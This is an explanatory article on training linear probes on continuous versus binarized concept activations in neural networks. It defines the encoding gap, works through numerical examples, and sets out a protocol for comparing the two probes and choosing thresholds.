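# Linear probes on binarized and continuous concept activations in neural networks

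## What are concept activations, and what changes when they are reduced to 0 or 1?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal numbers without changing the network. Its accuracy measures how easily a linear rule can extract a given piece of information from those numbers. Some of the numbers are concept activations, which people can interpret as the presence or strength of a concept. For example, one rises when a photograph contains a lamp, and another when a text contains the word "hot".

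A researcher can train a linear probe on the original concept activations or binarize them first, replacing each value with 1 if it exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Binarization keeps whether a concept is active but discards how strongly. If a probe trained on the binary values performs as well as one trained on the original values, a linear classifier did not need the activation strengths for the task. If it performs worse, either the strengths mattered or the threshold was poorly chosen.

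### Activations, ReLU units and linear probes

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each unit in a layer takes the numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias. Jung, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations*, call this sum the pre-activation. The unit then applies a fixed non-linear function to it, and the result is the unit's activation. In the standard benchmark networks for image classification, such as VGG and ResNet, that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

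ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU unit turns every negative pre-activation into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, so −2.3 becomes 0 and 1.7 stays 1.7. ReLU therefore already partly binarizes the pre-activations.

The activations of one layer form a list of numbers, a vector h(x) for the input x. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the probe as a way to measure what such a vector makes available at each depth of a network. The researcher freezes the network, runs labelled inputs through it, records h(x) for each, and fits a linear classifier to the recorded vectors. For a yes/no question this is logistic regression:

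P(y = 1 | x) = σ(w · h(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w holds one weight per activation, b is a bias, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means choosing w and b so that the probe assigns high probability to the correct answers. With more than two classes, a matrix W replaces w, and the softmax function replaces σ, turning one score per class into probabilities that sum to 1. Fitting the probe doesn't change the network, which is why Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers.

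A linear probe measures how well a linear rule can use the information in a layer. This can improve from layer to layer, even though a later layer can't contain more information about the input than the layer that feeds it. Alain and Bengio attached probes to ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into the thousand classes of ImageNet. The probe on the raw input got 99% of validation images wrong, while the probe after the last block got 31% wrong, because the layers in between had rearranged the information into a form that a linear rule could use. Similarly, binarization can destroy information and never adds any, but it doesn't necessarily lower a linear probe's accuracy.

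### Where concept activations come from

Some concept activations are single hidden units that nobody designed to represent a concept. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) describe a unit in a place-recognition network that responds to table lamps, and another in an object classifier that responds to bicycle wheels. To find such units systematically, they computed the level that each unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions. They marked the regions above that level and compared them with regions that people had labelled "lamp", "wheel" and so on. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap, divided by the total area that the two sets of regions covered, exceeded 0.04, which is a lenient cutoff. The match between unit and concept therefore already depended on thresholding the activation.

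Language models also have units of this sort. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists individual neurons with short descriptions, including one in layer 16 that responds to the word "hot" and its variants.

In a concept bottleneck model, concept activations get their meaning from training. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) resizes one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per named concept. An extra term in the training objective trains each unit to match human annotations of its concept, and the last part of the network predicts the class from those units alone. The paper's bird model predicts one of 200 species from 112 yes/no concepts, such as wing colours and beak shapes. Its knee x-ray model uses ten graded concepts, such as the narrowing of the joint space.

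The bird concepts are annotated as 0 or 1, but the model's units produce real-valued scores, which a sigmoid turns into probabilities. The benchmark paper *Measuring What Matters* (2026) still uses this arrangement, with annotations of 0 or 1 and concept detectors that each output a probability between them. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the term "soft concept encoding" for models that pass the real-valued scores to the class predictor. With hard concepts, the class predictor instead receives only 0 or 1.

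Sparse autoencoders exist because most single units are hard to read. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, start from the observation that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A proposed explanation, superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons and so has to let their directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the overlap. It takes an activation vector h from the frozen language model and rewrites it as a much longer list of feature activations f, from which it then reconstructs the original vector:

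f = ReLU(W h + b), ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Each dᵢ is a learned direction, and M is usually far larger than the length of h. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature activations. The penalty makes most activations exactly zero on any given input. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still defines the method in essentially the same way.

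Researchers name the features last, by looking at the texts on which each feature is active and describing what those texts share. Cunningham and colleagues found features that respond only to apostrophes, or only to the word "the". Researchers disagree about how far such features match anything the language model itself uses. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) makes extensive use of these findings but lists several known failures: features that don't generalise beyond the training data, features that split or absorb one another, and features that reflect statistical artefacts.

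### Binarization and the encoding gap

Write s(x) = (s₁(x), …, s_k(x)) for the k continuous concept activations that a network produces on input x. Binarization replaces them by d(x), where

dᵢ(x) = 1 if sᵢ(x) > tᵢ, and dᵢ(x) = 0 otherwise.

The numbers tᵢ are thresholds, and the vector d(x) is the on/off pattern of the input. For ReLU units, Jung and colleagues set every threshold to zero, so a unit is on whenever its output is positive. Zero is an equally natural threshold for sparse autoencoder features. It is useless for the probabilities of a concept bottleneck model, because a sigmoid keeps them all above zero. The obvious candidate there is 0.5.

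Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, fit one linear probe to s(x) and another to d(x), both with the same labels, and define the encoding gap as the difference:

encoding gap = Acc(probe on s) − Acc(probe on d)

If the probe on continuous scores is right on 70% of test images and the probe on binary patterns is right on 65%, the gap is five percentage points. A negative gap means the probe on binary patterns was more accurate. The native accuracy is the accuracy of the model's own output. It can differ from both probe accuracies because the model may have a more flexible final stage than a linear probe, or may reach its answer through routes that bypass the concept activations.

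To see what thresholding does to individual images, suppose a concept bottleneck model assigns these scores to two photographs of birds, and the threshold is 0.5 for every concept.

| | Red wing | Curved beak | Striped tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A, continuous | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Image A, thresholded | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Image B, continuous | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Image B, thresholded | 1 | 0 | 0 |

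Binarizing removes the largest difference between the two images, 0.40 on the red wing, as well as the difference of 0.30 on the striped tail. The smallest difference, 0.04 on the curved beak, becomes a full unit because the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A probe on the binary patterns can still distinguish A from B, but only by the beak, where both scores were close to the threshold.

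Another image, C, has scores 0.60, 0.99 and 0.45. Its pattern is 1, 1, 0, the same as that of A. If A and C belong to different species, no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can classify both correctly from their patterns alone.

Collisions of this kind become less of a worry as the number of concepts grows. Three concepts allow 2³ = 8 patterns, while the 112 bird concepts allow about 5 × 10³³, far more than the 200 species need. How well the species can be told apart then depends on which of these patterns real images produce and whether a linear rule can sort them.

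Binarized activations also depend on the choice of axes. Rotating a layer's axes can change the on/off pattern, because each threshold applies to one coordinate at a time. A linear probe on continuous activations can absorb the rotation into its weights and classify exactly as before. Bau and colleagues found that the choice of axes matters for concepts as well. When they randomly rotated the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, it had 80% fewer distinct concept detectors, although it could support the same classifications. This gives some reason to threshold the units themselves rather than arbitrary mixtures of them.

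### What the probe has to predict

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which answers counted as correct. For example, if a network misclassifies a photograph of a raven as a crow, a researcher could train a probe to predict either the true label, "raven", or the network's output, "crow". The researcher could also train it to predict a property outside the classification task, such as whether the bird is sitting on a branch.

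Alain and Bengio train their probes on the true labels, as do Saralajew and colleagues, so probe accuracy can be compared directly with native accuracy. A probe trained to predict the model's output should instead be measured by fidelity, the share of inputs on which probe and model give the same answer, right or wrong. Equal accuracies are weak evidence that a probe has reconstructed how the model decides, because fidelity can still be low. For example, if a model and a probe are each right on 70% of images but never err on the same image, they agree on only 40%.

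An outside property can be anything that someone can label. For example, *LPASS* (2025), a paper on detecting software vulnerabilities, mentions predicting the number of lines in a piece of code from a language model's internal states. Such properties need not behave like class labels. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) probed small ImageNet classifiers for two concepts, snakes and abrupt transitions from fine to coarse visual texture. Accuracy on snakes rose through to the deepest layers, which is unsurprising because 17 of the ImageNet classes are snakes. Accuracy on texture transitions peaked in the middle of the network and then declined. An encoding gap measured for one target may well not carry over to another target at the same layer.

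Concept probes can also detect things that usually appear with a concept, rather than the concept itself. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 visual concepts on ResNet-50 and reached an average accuracy of 81%. They then collected images that a probe had wrongly classified as containing its concept, and used them as the positive examples for a second probe. The second probe still detected the concept with 74% accuracy, although it had not been trained on any images of it. A "horse" probe, for example, evidently relies heavily on whatever tends to accompany horses in photographs. A gap between two such probes may therefore reflect how strongly these accompanying features are present as much as how strongly the concept is.

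### Presence or strength

A concept activation carries two kinds of information, which is the reason for training two probes. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) distinguish whether a sparse autoencoder's feature is active, meaning its activation is above zero, from how much of the feature is present, which the activation's size estimates. They argue that the usual training penalty works for detecting features but makes the size estimates too low, because it rewards small values. In their simplest example, a feature whose correct activation is 1 comes out as 1/2. To fix this, they compute an on/off gate and a magnitude separately, multiply the two, and apply the penalty only to the gate. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps that separation in a design for features with opposite signs.

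Even an undistorted magnitude means different things for different concepts. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that for gradable properties such as loudness or redness, it will tend to follow the degree of the property in the scene. For an entity such as the Golden Gate Bridge, it is better understood as how strongly the input evokes the bridge. So when a probe is less accurate on binarized activations, the lost information may be about the scene, or it may be closer to the model's confidence.

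Some researchers expect activation strengths to matter little. *SHADE* (2018), a paper on training image classifiers, rests on the intuition that a binary variable can capture most of what a neuron encodes about the class. If so, the encoding gap should be close to zero for such networks. The question is more recent for features from language models. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen et al., 2025) studies the effect of binarization, among other questions.

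In other cases, reducing activations to 0 or 1 loses information. Cunningham and colleagues describe a single dimension of a language model that represents apostrophes in one range of its activation and other things in other ranges, so a single threshold could not separate them all. *SharedSAE* (2026), which fits one feature dictionary to several language models, notes that two models may select the same features for a token (a word or piece of a word) but give them unrelated magnitudes. Their on/off patterns would then be identical, but a probe fitted to one model's continuous activations could fail on the other's.

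## Why can thresholding lower, preserve or raise a linear probe's accuracy?

That thresholding never adds information follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If X is a vector of activations, Y is the label, and t is any function of X, such as binarization, then

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is the mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about the other. Binarization also can't raise the accuracy of the best possible classifier, because any classifier for on/off patterns can be used on continuous activations, with the same accuracy, by thresholding them first.

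Thresholding can raise a linear probe's accuracy because it is nonlinear. A linear probe on binarized activations can therefore represent rules that a linear probe on continuous activations cannot.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a kind of information that takes such restrictions into account. Choose a family V of permitted predictors, for example all linear probes. The V-information from X to Y is

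I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average value of −log p(correct label) that any predictor in V can reach using X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without X. If V contains every predictor, V-information equals mutual information and obeys the data processing inequality. If V is smaller, processing can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power, the encrypted text is as informative as the plain text, but a program that only handles ordinary language learns almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses V-information to test datasets, makes the same point about feature functions in general: they create no new information but can make existing information more usable.

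Binarization discards information, but it may also make the remaining information easier for a linear probe to use. The encoding gap can be positive, zero or negative, depending on which effect is larger.

### When the strength carries the answer

Suppose a single activation s takes the value 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9, depending on which of four equally likely classes the input belongs to. With several classes, a linear probe chooses the one with the highest score, or logit. Let the logit for a class with value m be

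2m·s − m²

This is linear in s, and it always favours the class whose value is closest to s. The reason is that (s − m)² = s² − (2m·s − m²), and s² is the same for every class, so the highest logit belongs to the smallest distance. The probe classifies all four correctly:

| Activation s | Logit, class 0.1 | Logit, class 0.4 | Logit, class 0.6 | Logit, class 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.01** | −0.08 | −0.24 | −0.63 |
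| 0.4 | 0.07 | **0.16** | 0.12 | −0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.32 | **0.36** | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.72 | **0.81** |

A threshold at 0.5 turns the first two values into 0 and the last two into 1. The probe can now predict only one class for each binary value, so it is right on at most two of the four classes. Its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, and the activation's mutual information with the label drops from two bits to one. No other single threshold would do better, since it would also produce at most two values. Leakage in concept bottleneck models can work similarly, with the graded part of a concept score revealing the class.

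A poorly placed threshold can lower accuracy even when the label depends only on whether the concept is present. For example, suppose a ReLU unit outputs 2.0 whenever its concept is present, and when the concept is absent, it outputs 0 half the time and 0.05 the other half. If half of all inputs contain the concept, a linear probe on the continuous activation is always right. Thresholding at zero maps both 0.05 and 2.0 to 1, which reduces accuracy to 75%, whereas a threshold of 1.0 would keep it at 100%.

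### When the strength gets in the way

In another example, the label is positive only when two concepts are both active. The four equally common inputs have activation pairs (0, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 5), which are negative, and (1, 1), which is positive.

No linear probe can classify all four correctly. The positive point lies inside the triangle that the negative points form:

(1, 1) = 0.6·(0, 0) + 0.2·(5, 0) + 0.2·(0, 5)

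A linear probe's score at a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of its scores at those points. Since (1, 1) is a weighted average of the three negative points, a probe that scores all three below zero must also score (1, 1) below zero. A linear probe can therefore classify at most three of the four points correctly, or 75%.

Thresholding at zero turns the points into (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The label is the logical AND of the two coordinates, and the score d₁ + d₂ − 1.5 is positive only for (1, 1). The probe on binary patterns classifies all four correctly, so the encoding gap is −25 percentage points. Binarization added no information, since a nonlinear classifier that checks whether s₁·s₂ is positive classifies the original points perfectly.

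The gain from thresholding depends on how much stronger a concept is when it appears alone. In the original example, a single strong concept outweighs two weak ones, so a linear probe on the continuous values can't separate that case from the one where both are present. If the lone concepts had strength 1.5 instead of 5, the sum s₁ + s₂ would be at most 1.5 for the negative points and 2 for the positive one, and the probe could separate them.

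The gain also depends on the label. If the same four inputs are instead labelled positive when exactly one concept is active, the positives are (5, 0) and (0, 5), and the rule s₁ + s₂ > 3 identifies them. On the binary patterns, this label is the "exclusive or", which no linear rule can compute, so accuracy falls to 75%. Changing only the label therefore moves the encoding gap from −25 to +25 points.

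A linear rule on thresholded values is a nonlinear rule on the original values, and some methods use this deliberately. *Sign Stable Projections, Sign Cauchy Projections and Chi-Square Kernels* (2013) describes a method that computes random weighted sums of a data vector's coordinates, keeps only their signs, and trains a linear classifier on the resulting bits. With enough bits, this approximates a nonlinear kernel classifier on the original data, which compares inputs using a nonlinear measure of similarity. However, these bits come from new random sums, while an encoding gap concerns the units a network already has.

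### Heavy tails and regularization

Binarization can also help when a linear rule on the continuous activations exists but the fitting procedure has trouble finding it. This is most likely when magnitudes are heavy-tailed, with most active values small and a few very large.

Suppose a feature is 0 on 90% of inputs, 1 on 9.9% and 100 on the remaining 0.1%, and the label is whether the feature is active. Any boundary between 0 and 1 gives perfect accuracy. Researchers often rescale activations to a standard deviation of 1 and penalise the sum of the squared weights, a form of regularization that discourages fitting noise. The rare values of 100 raise the feature's standard deviation to about 3.2, so the step from 0 to 1 is only 0.32 after rescaling. The binarized feature has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the same step becomes 3.3.

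Without the feature, a logistic probe can only predict the base rate of 10%, which is a score of about −2.2 before the sigmoid. The feature must add roughly 2.2 to that score for the probe to label an ordinary active input as positive. This takes a weight of about 7 for the continuous feature and 0.66 for the binary one. The penalty is proportional to the squared weight, so it is about 110 times larger for the continuous feature. A strong penalty can therefore make the continuous probe label nearly every input negative, with an accuracy close to 90%, while the binary probe stays at 100%.

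Labelling errors also do more damage when activations are continuous. Suppose the continuous probe, before rescaling, has weight 2 and bias −1. An input with activation 100 and a wrong negative label then adds about 199 to the training loss. With the same weight and bias, the same error adds about 1.3 after binarization. Fitting the continuous probe will shrink its weight considerably to avoid the larger loss.

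For linear regression with bounded weights, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of estimating V-information from a sample. The bound grows with (k_x + k_y)², where k_x and k_y are the greatest lengths of the input and target vectors. A pattern of 100 binary units has length at most 10. If one continuous activation reaches 100, and the targets have length at most 1, the bound is more than 80 times as large as for the binary pattern. This worst-case bound doesn't predict how a particular logistic probe will behave, but it suggests that a linear fit needs more data when activations have large magnitudes.

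Weakening the penalty or compressing the large values would shrink a negative encoding gap with this cause. Such a gap would reflect the probe's training more than how the network represents the concept.

### How many binary units preserve an angle

Although one binary unit carries very little information about a graded quantity, a thousand of them can carry a great deal if each divides the input space in a different place.

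Take a unit with weight vector r and no bias. It is on when r · x > 0, so its on/off state records on which side of a hyperplane the input x lies. A hyperplane is the equivalent of a straight line in a plane, and without a bias it passes through the origin. If r points in a random direction, the probability that two inputs at angle θ end up on different sides is

P(different bits) = θ / 180°

*Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming* (Goemans and Williamson, 1995) proves that a random hyperplane through the origin separates two inputs at an angle of θ degrees with probability θ/180. Only the plane containing both inputs matters. The hyperplane cuts this plane along a line through the origin, and all directions of that line are equally likely. The line separates the inputs when it falls within the angle between them, which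 is the case for θ out of every 180 degrees.

*Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms* (Charikar, 2002) turned the rule into a method for comparing large numbers of vectors, now known as random-hyperplane hashing. Each random vector r gives an input x one bit, which is 1 if r · x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. A program can then estimate the angle between two inputs from the number of bits on which they differ (the Hamming distance), without using the original vectors.

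For two inputs 60 degrees apart, each random unit gives different bits with probability 1/3. *Hypercube LSH for approximate near neighbors* (2017) uses the same figure when it gives (2/3)^d as the probability that d random hyperplanes all leave such a pair together. With 10 units, the two inputs share a complete pattern 1.7% of the time. With 1,000 units they differ on about 333 bits, with a standard deviation of

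√(1000 · 1/3 · 2/3) ≈ 15

An error of 15 bits corresponds to 2.7 degrees, so the pattern preserves the angle quite precisely even though no single unit does.

A linear probe with a squared-weight penalty depends on its training inputs only through their inner products. For two continuous vectors of length 1 separated by an angle θ, the inner product is cos θ. If their bits are written as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the inner product of the two bit patterns, divided by the number of units, is close to 1 − 2θ/180°. At 60 degrees, the two formulas give 1/2 and 1/3. Both fall from 1 to −1 as the angle grows from 0 to 180 degrees, so they rank pairs of inputs in the same order. A linear probe on many random bits therefore uses similarities close to those used by a probe on the original vectors, and will often reach a similar accuracy.

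The angle estimate must be accurate for every pair of inputs in a dataset, and 10,000 inputs form about 50 million pairs. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent random values strays from its expectation, shows that about 4,600 random units preserve all of these angles to within 9 degrees, with 99% probability. Plan and Vershynin (2011), in *Dimension reduction by random hyperplane tessellations*, extend such guarantees to infinite sets of inputs on a sphere. The number of units they require depends on the set's effective dimension, which can be far below the number of coordinates. Under their guarantee, halving the permitted error takes 64 times as many units. They also show that inputs with the same pattern must lie close together, though *Quantization and Compressive Sensing* (2014) points out that such inputs need not be identical.

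Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, use this mathematics to prove that the on/off pattern of a ReLU layer with random Gaussian weights approximately preserves the angles between inputs of length 1. Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, found a sign error in a separate theorem in the 2015 paper, about how the continuous outputs shrink distances. They showed that distances shrink more, not less, for inputs at larger angles. They don't dispute the result about on/off patterns.

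A layer of this kind conveys far less information than the number of conceivable patterns suggests. *Robust 1-Bit Compressive Sensing via Binary Stable Embeddings of Sparse Vectors* (Jacques, Laska and colleagues, 2011) shows that if signals lie in a K-dimensional subspace, the signs of M measurements carry at most K·log₂(2eM/K) bits. For ten dimensions and 1,000 units, that is about 91 bits rather than 1,000, so most of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns never occur.

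### Where the guarantee stops

When the hyperplanes pass through the origin, the on/off pattern carries no information about the input vector's length, because x and 3x turn on the same units. Jacques and colleagues note this loss of scale and restrict their analysis to signals of length 1.

For some labels, thresholding lowers a linear probe's accuracy to chance. Giryes and colleagues mention two concentric spheres, with one class on each. If the spheres have radii 1 and 3 and the inputs pass through 1,000 random ReLU units without biases, the activations sum to about 400 for the inner sphere and 1,200 for the outer one, with standard deviations of about 20 and 55. A linear probe on the continuous activations therefore separates the classes almost perfectly. The on/off patterns are equally likely under both classes, so accuracy falls to 50% after thresholding. Giryes and colleagues argue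 that such cases are rare in real signals.

Trained networks also have biases, which move the hyperplanes away from the origin, so whether a unit turns on can depend on the input's length as well as its direction. For example, a unit that turns on only when r · x exceeds 2 is off for an input with r · x = 1 but on for the same input at three times the length. Plan and Vershynin prove that a suitable set of shifted hyperplanes preserves ordinary distances, including differences in length. But the θ/180° rule no longer applies when the hyperplanes are shifted.

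The position of the data relative to the origin also matters. The points (0, 1) and (0, −1) are 180 degrees apart, so they differ on every bit. Adding 10 to each first coordinate gives (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are only 11 degrees apart and differ on about 6% of bits. A linear probe on the continuous values can undo the shift with its bias, but thresholding removes most of the difference between the points.

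Training also breaks the assumption that units are independent, because it can make many units respond to much the same thing. If 1,000 units form 100 groups of ten identical units, two inputs 60 degrees apart still differ on 333 bits on average, but the standard deviation rises from 15 bits to 47, which corresponds to an error of 8.5 degrees. The layer is then no more precise than one with 100 independent units.

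In *The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks*, Anderson and Berg (2017) calculate that a random vector with many coordinates lies only about 37 degrees from its binarized version (using −1 and 1), whereas two unrelated random vectors are about 90 degrees apart. Trained weights don't point in random directions, and the paper provides some evidence on how much this matters. In an image network trained with binary weights and activations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, binarizing the activations barely disturbed their dot products with the weights. A linear probe's scores are dot products of the same kind. Binarizing the weights caused noticeable disturbance in the first layer, which receives the raw pixels. They suspect that the main directions of variation in pixel data are not randomly oriented relative to the axes along which thresholding operates.

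The accuracy lost to binarization also varies with how a layer distributes its activity. In *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations*, Asghari, Ram and Sinha (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on 73 tabular classification tasks. Some networks had an ordinary ReLU layer, while others kept only the largest values in the layer, at most a tenth of them, and set the rest to zero. The researchers trained each type with continuous hidden units and with binary ones. In the sparse layers, the median loss from binarization was zero at every width. ReLU layers lost about 0.4 percentage points when the layer was 128 or 256 times as wide as the input, and nothing detectable when it was narrower.

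The number of units alone would suggest the opposite trend, with the widest layers losing least. The trend is uncertain because the set of usable datasets changed with the width, and Asghari and colleagues advise against comparing across widths. They also trained their networks with binary units in place, so the weights could adapt, whereas a probed network's weights are frozen. On 48 regression tasks, where the target is a number, binarization reduced R², the share of the target's variance that the model explains, for both types of layer. The median loss was 0.010 to 0.037 for the sparse layers and 0.015 to 0.068 for the ReLU layers. As in the four-class example, the discarded strengths matter more when the target makes finer distinctions.

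### A single unit's code and a population code

These results require distinguishing what one unit encodes from what a whole layer encodes. In a population code, many units jointly represent a quantity that none of them represents well alone. A threshold unit cannot pass on the amplitude of its input, but *An Exponential Improvement on the Memorization Capacity of Deep Threshold Networks* (Rajput, Papailiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) shows that enough random threshold units give every input in a dataset its own binary code, provided that the inputs are some minimum angle apart. If a random unit separates two inputs at angle θ with probability θ/180°, some choice of weights for 311 units gives a different code to each of 10,000 inputs that are at least 10 degrees apart.

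A unique code doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will succeed. Rajput and colleagues use several further layers to turn their codes into arbitrary labels. But a linear probe can do well if the units divide up the quantity in an orderly way, as the four classes from earlier illustrate. Let three ReLU units all receive the score s, with biases of −0.25, −0.5 and −0.75:

| Score s | Continuous activations | On/off pattern | Units on |
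|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.15, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.35, 0.10, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.65, 0.40, 0.15 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

The number of active units, n, now identifies the class. A linear probe on the binarized activations classifies all four inputs correctly if it gives each class the logit 2j·n − j², where j is the number of active units that belongs to that class. A probe on the continuous activations also reaches 100%. The encoding gap has fallen from 50 points to zero, although the underlying quantity and every unit's response to it are still graded.

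An encoding gap near zero can therefore occur in two kinds of layer. In one, each concept is either on or off. In the other, many units share a graded code, and their combined pattern after thresholding preserves the information that each unit loses. Probing units individually can distinguish the two. A probe on the first of the three units above is 100% accurate with the continuous activation and 50% accurate with the binary one, whereas a unit that only outputs 0 or 1 has no gap.

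## How are the two probes set up so that their accuracies can be compared?

An encoding gap is easiest to interpret when thresholding is the only thing that differs between the two probes. The researcher therefore uses the same network, inputs, labels and fitting method for both:

1. Split the labelled inputs into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
2. Freeze the network, run every input through it and store the activations.
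3. If an input has many tokens or image positions, pool their activations into one vector.
4. Copy the vectors and threshold the copy.
5. Fit one probe to the continuous vectors and another to the binary ones, on the same training inputs.
6. Choose the regularization strength of each probe separately, on the validation set.
7. Measure both probes on the test set, and repeat the procedure with several random seeds.

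### Fitting the probes

The binary patterns need their own probe, because one trained on the continuous values can fail on them. Suppose an activation is 10 when its concept is present and 0 otherwise. A probe with weight 1 and bias −5 is always right on these values. Binarization changes them to 1 and 0, so the probe's score is −4 or −5 and it always predicts "absent". A new probe with weight 1 and bias −0.5 is always right on the binary values. *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers* (2015) describes this effect in image networks. Thresholding the last layer's features hurt performance badly with the old classifier, and retraining only the classifier raised it to 98.37%.

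Each probe also needs its own regularization strength, because binarization changes the scale of the activations. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) compared probes on GPT-4o's raw activations with probes on its sparse autoencoder features. The best value of the regularization setting C, where smaller values mean a stronger penalty, was about 0.1 for the features and 0.001 for the raw activations. A single shared value would have put at least one of the probes at a disadvantage. The same problem can arise with continuous and binary versions of the same features, which they didn't compare. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the penalty was about 110 times larger for the continuous feature.

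Feature selection can also cause a gap between the two probes' accuracies. Tillman and Mossing rank features by how much their mean activation differs between the two classes and keep about 1,000 of them. If a researcher ranks features by their continuous activations and uses the same selection for the binary probe, the selection may favour the continuous probe. It is safer to use all features, or to also try a ranking based on the binary values.

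The choice of optimizer also matters when there are few training inputs. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained each of their concept probes on 50 images with the concept and 50 without, using far more activations than images. Logistic regression classified every training image correctly for all 148 concepts. In that case, without a penalty on the weights, the training loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so no finite weights minimize it, and different optimizers can reach quite different weights. Both probes should therefore use the same optimizer and run to convergence. Training accuracy is useless for measuring the gap between the probes here, since both may reach 100%.

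### Test inputs and random seeds

The test set shouldn't contain near-copies of training inputs. One of Tillman and Mossing's datasets contains several answers to the same question, so they kept all answers to a question together in either the training set or the test set.

Both probes should also face the same test inputs. Let n be the number of test inputs, n_c the number that only the continuous probe gets right, and n_b the number that only the binary probe gets right. Then

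encoding gap = (n_c − n_b) / n

Testing both probes on the same inputs measures the gap in accuracy more precisely than using separate test sets, because inputs that both probes get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. For example, Saralajew and colleagues test on 5,794 bird photographs. If both probes are right on about 70% of images, separate test sets of that size would give the gap a standard error of 0.85 percentage points. If the probes share the test set, and each is the only one to get 5% of the images right, the standard error is 0.4 points. It would be 1.4 points under the same assumptions for Tillman and Mossing's smaller test set for detecting harassment, which has 522 passages.

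A single trained network may also be unusual, so Saralajew and colleagues train each concept model with three random seeds. In one of their configurations, the continuous probe averaged 32.04% accuracy and the binary probe 31.81%, with standard deviations of 0.70 and 0.54 points. This 0.23-point gap could easily be due to chance. Calculating the gap for each seed and reporting the standard deviation of those gaps would be more informative, because a seed that produces a good network probably raises both probes' accuracies.

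Gallifant and colleagues instead use published sparse autoencoders and apply five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and uses each part once for testing. This measures how much the result depends on the data, but not how much it depends on the particular autoencoder. The latter may not be negligible, since *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) points out that scores on an existing benchmark for sparse autoencoders vary substantially between runs.

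### Where to put the threshold

A single cut-off rarely suits every feature. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) found that the maximum activations of sparse autoencoder features on GPT-2 small varied widely, so one feature might never reach a fixed cut-off while another might almost always exceed it. They therefore counted a feature as active when it reached at least 20% of its own maximum. They used this rule to compare features in neighbouring layers rather than to train probes, but a fixed cut-off causes the same problem when activations are binarized for a probe.

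| Threshold rule | Source | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero | Jung and colleagues for ReLU units; Chanin and Garriga-Alonso for sparse autoencoder features | Any positive value means the concept is present | Weak noise counts as presence |
| Concept probability above 0.5 | Saralajew and colleagues, in the equivalent form "score above 0" | Present and absent concepts fall on either side of 0.5 | Rare concepts may never reach 0.5 |
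| Pooled activation above a fixed value | Gallifant and colleagues, with a value of 1 | All features have similar scales, and all texts similar lengths | Long texts turn on more features |
| Fraction of the feature's maximum | Balcells and colleagues, with 20% | The maximum is typical of strong activations | One extreme value sets the threshold too high |
| Tuned per feature on validation data | General practice in classification | There are enough labels to find a good value | Thresholds fit noise |

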